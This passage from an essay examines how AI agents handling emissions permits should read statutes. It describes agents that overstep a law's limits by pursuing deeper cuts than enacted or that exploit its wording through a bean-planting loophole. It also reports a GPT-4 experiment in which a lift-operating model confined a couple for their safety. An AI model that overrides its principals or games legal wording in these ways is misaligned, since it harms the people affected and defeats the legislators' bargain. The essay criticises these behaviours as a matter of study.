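A more sophisticated agent that discovered the farm bloc's limit and aimed for 50 would also be wrong. The bloc's willingness to tolerate 50 doesn't show that the other 45 supporters would have accepted it, and in any case nobody enacted it. A pivotal player's limit can help rule out a reading of unclear words, but it can't replace a number the statute states clearly.

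The purpose can still help settle questions the law leaves open. Suppose the law doesn't specify whether factories must measure their emissions or may estimate them. Requiring measurement serves the purpose, because factories that estimate could exaggerate their cuts, and nothing in the text or the bargain counts against requiring it. A factory owner may choose to cut by 80, but the agent goes wrong when it uses the government's power to force others to do so.

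The damage would probably extend to later laws. Farming members who saw an agent work around their exemption would have little reason to trust another exemption, and might vote against the next emissions bill. An agent that cut emissions by 40 extra units this year could therefore leave them higher in the long run.

He and colleagues report a small real example of the same mistake. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown over a deadly virus. The model decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety. It let them out only after it was told that time had passed and reasoned that keeping them there might do more harm than good. GPT-4 is long out of date, and Asimov's rule almost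 encourages this behaviour, but nobody who installs a lift wants it to put passengers' safety above everything else.

### An agent that exploits the wording

The opposite failure is to follow the law's words in a way that defeats every aim anyone had. Suppose the law defines a farm as "any site where crops are grown for sale". A steel company tells its agent to reduce the cost of complying, and the agent has the steelworks plant a row of beans by the car park and sell them at the gate. On the most literal reading, the steelworks is now a farm, and it goes on polluting. If every factory did this, the required cut of 40 would fall to zero.

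Kolt and colleagues worry about this kind of behaviour and warn of "legal zero-days", flaws in the law that nobody has yet noticed, by analogy with undiscovered flaws in software. They point out that lawyers exploit loopholes for their clients all the time, and that AI systems could help legislatures find and close them.

One can reject the bean trick without believing that the legislature had a single intent. The members who cared about the climate wanted less pollution, while the farming members wanted to protect farms and gained nothing if a steelworks was treated as a farm. These aims conflict on many questions, but both are reasons to reject the trick. A textualist can reach the same result by asking whether a reasonable reader of the definition in context would think it covered a steelworks.

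This reasoning can fail because legislators sometimes accept odd wording to win a colleague's vote. If the record showed that a member with a steelworks in her district had insisted on the definition, the agent might be claiming exactly what she had bargained for. A finding of "no plausible purpose" therefore depends on the available evidence, and an agent should look for evidence of a bargain before making one.

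### Six possible instructions

Designers could give the permit agent a more precise instruction than "serve the purpose". Suppose the emissions law also contains a rider that exempts one ferry company from its port fees, and leaves "farm" undefined. An earlier draft defined the word to include heated greenhouses, but the coalition could not agree about them and dropped the definition. Years later, companies start growing meat in steel tanks, which no member had imagined. The table lists what each instruction would lead an agent to do, based on argument rather than experiment.

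| Instruction | Port fees (rider) | Greenhouses (deliberate ambiguity) | Meat grown in tanks (new situation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the text | Waives the fees as written | Picks the more usual sense of "farm" | Asks if "farm" covers it, and may find no answer |
| Apply objectified intent | Waives them, without looking for a link to emissions | Picks the sense a reasonable reader would prefer | Asks what a reader would think the exemption was for |
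| Reconstruct the bargain | Waives them, but goes no further than members accepted | Finds that members agreed on no answer | Guesses what the coalition would have accepted |
| Follow the current legislature | May narrow the waiver if today's members dislike it | Guesses what could pass today | Guesses what could pass today |
| Defer to courts | Waives them unless a court has ruled otherwise | Follows a ruling or tries to predict one | Predicts a ruling from distant precedents |
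| Ask a human | Asks a question it didn't need to ask | Gets a decision from someone accountable | Gets a decision, perhaps slowly |

The rider is the easiest of the three. An agent told only to reduce emissions would have no reason to waive port fees, although the waiver is as much a part of the law as the cut of 40. Most of the instructions in the table avoid that mistake. An instruction to follow the current legislature might not, because today's members may oppose the waiver even though it remains in force until a new law repeals it.

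Greenhouses are a harder case because the coalition deliberately left the choice to someone else. An agent that applies the text or objectified intent can still choose a reading, but reporting that the legislature had decided the matter would be misleading. The agent should say that the words allow two readings and explain why it prefers one.

An agent that reconstructs the bargain would find the earlier draft and see that there was no agreement to enforce. It could read every report and speech in minutes, an advantage over a human judge, but that wouldn't make an unreliable statement more reliable. This ability might even encourage members to fill the record with statements aimed at agents, much as the Republicans who wrote the conference report on the securities law used the report to press their own reading of the law.

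An AI system told to follow the current legislature would face the difficulty that what Congress "wants" can depend on which chamber writes the bill. Designers may find this approach attractive because a model could estimate each member's views from thousands of votes, but better estimates would not remove the difficulty. The approach also raises a question of power, because an agency that enforced its model's forecast of the next statute would be enforcing something nobody had passed. O'Keefe and colleagues defend law as a guide for AI because of the process that produces it, and a forecast hasn't been through that process.

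The Lawfare report notes that designers may want agents to judge whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would do. This works well when courts have settled the question. But before the Supreme Court interpreted "strong inference" in 2007, an agent would have had to predict different rules in New York and California. The report adds that judges' opinions often leave out part of their reasoning, so they are imperfect material for learning how judges decide. Designers would also have to keep the agent from predicting whether anybody will sue instead of how a court would rule, because it would then be close to a henchman rather than trying to obey the law.

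Asking a human suits the greenhouse case best, because somebody has to make a choice that the legislature avoided. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that interpretation is legitimate only when it comes from someone "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique". For permits, the right person to ask is an official with authority over them, whose decision a court can review, rather than the owner of the steelworks, who would readily approve the beans.

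O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent would be far less efficient if it had to consult a lawyer about every legal question. It could instead ask only when reasonable readings lead to different actions and a mistake would be hard to undo. To detect the first condition, one could adapt the method of He and colleagues by putting the question to the model under several interpretive instructions and referring it to a human if the answers differ. With very vague rules, this would refer almost every question, given that five models failed to agree on two of the rules in more than 85% of conversations. It might work better for statutes, where a definition or a number often settles the question.

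Designers can combine these instructions. An agent could apply clear text with its limits and riders, follow any court ruling, use objectified intent to choose between readings in routine cases, and refer the rest. It would then rarely need a theory of collective intent, but it would refer most of the questions that legislators had fought over.

### What speed and scale change

A natural reply is that human officials have the same problem. Kolt and colleagues make a version of this reply, pointing out that ambiguity affects all rules in ordinary language, including those developers already use to train models. The reply is largely right. A zealous human official could also pursue a cut of 80, and Shepsle's argument applies no matter who reads the statute. If officials may acceptably interpret laws that have no single intent behind them, the lack of one can't be a special reason to forbid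 an AI agent to do so.

An AI agent's mistakes are more likely than human officials' to occur in every office at once. Suppose 1,000 permit officers each have a 10% chance of misreading "farm". If they decide independently, about 100 will get it wrong, and greenhouse owners will notice that the next county does things differently. If one model with the same chance of error decides for all 1,000 offices, there is a 90% chance that no office gets it wrong and a 10% chance that every office does. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a mistake by the model is harder to notice because every county makes it. Once somebody finds it, though, the government can correct one model more easily than 100 officers.

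When legislative factions leave a statute ambiguous on purpose, each takes a chance on how it will later be read. An AI agent that applies one reading everywhere from its first day ends that uncertainty, at least until somebody sues. The person who writes the agent's instructions then has a power over the outcome that neither faction gave them, and might use it without knowing about the dispute.

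An agent's speed matters most when it exploits a loophole. One adviser might think of the bean trick and use it for a single client, which would leave the legislature time to respond, but copies of an agent could file the paperwork for every factory in the country within days. Even a quick response from Congress can take well over a year, as its reversal of the Supreme Court's ruling on unequal pay in *Ledbetter* did. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues more generally that agents could dutifully obey existing laws and still do harm, because legislators did not write those laws for systems with superhuman speed, scale and intelligence.

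Legislators also wrote existing laws expecting imperfect enforcement. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. The Lawfare report warns that automated monitoring could lead to strict enforcement of rules that officials rarely enforce now, including some that legislators never meant to be applied so aggressively. If the members who passed the emissions law required cuts of 40 but expected inspectors to miss a quarter of them, an agent that misses nothing would deliver 40 instead of the 30 they expected.

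The law requires 40, so that agent is not making the same mistake as the one that aimed for 80. Yet if weak enforcement was part of the bargain, as Easterbrook thinks it can be, some members have got stricter enforcement than they agreed to. The text supports the agent's approach, because the members enacted the number and not their expectations about inspectors. But a legislature that knows agents will enforce its laws can no longer rely on inspectors to be lenient, and will have to write any leniency into the bill.

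Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal duties could also slow agents down enough for people to monitor them and step in. For the greenhouses, the government could publish the reading of "farm" that its agent will apply, with reasons, some months in advance. Greenhouse owners and their opponents could then take the question to court while there was still only one decision to reverse.
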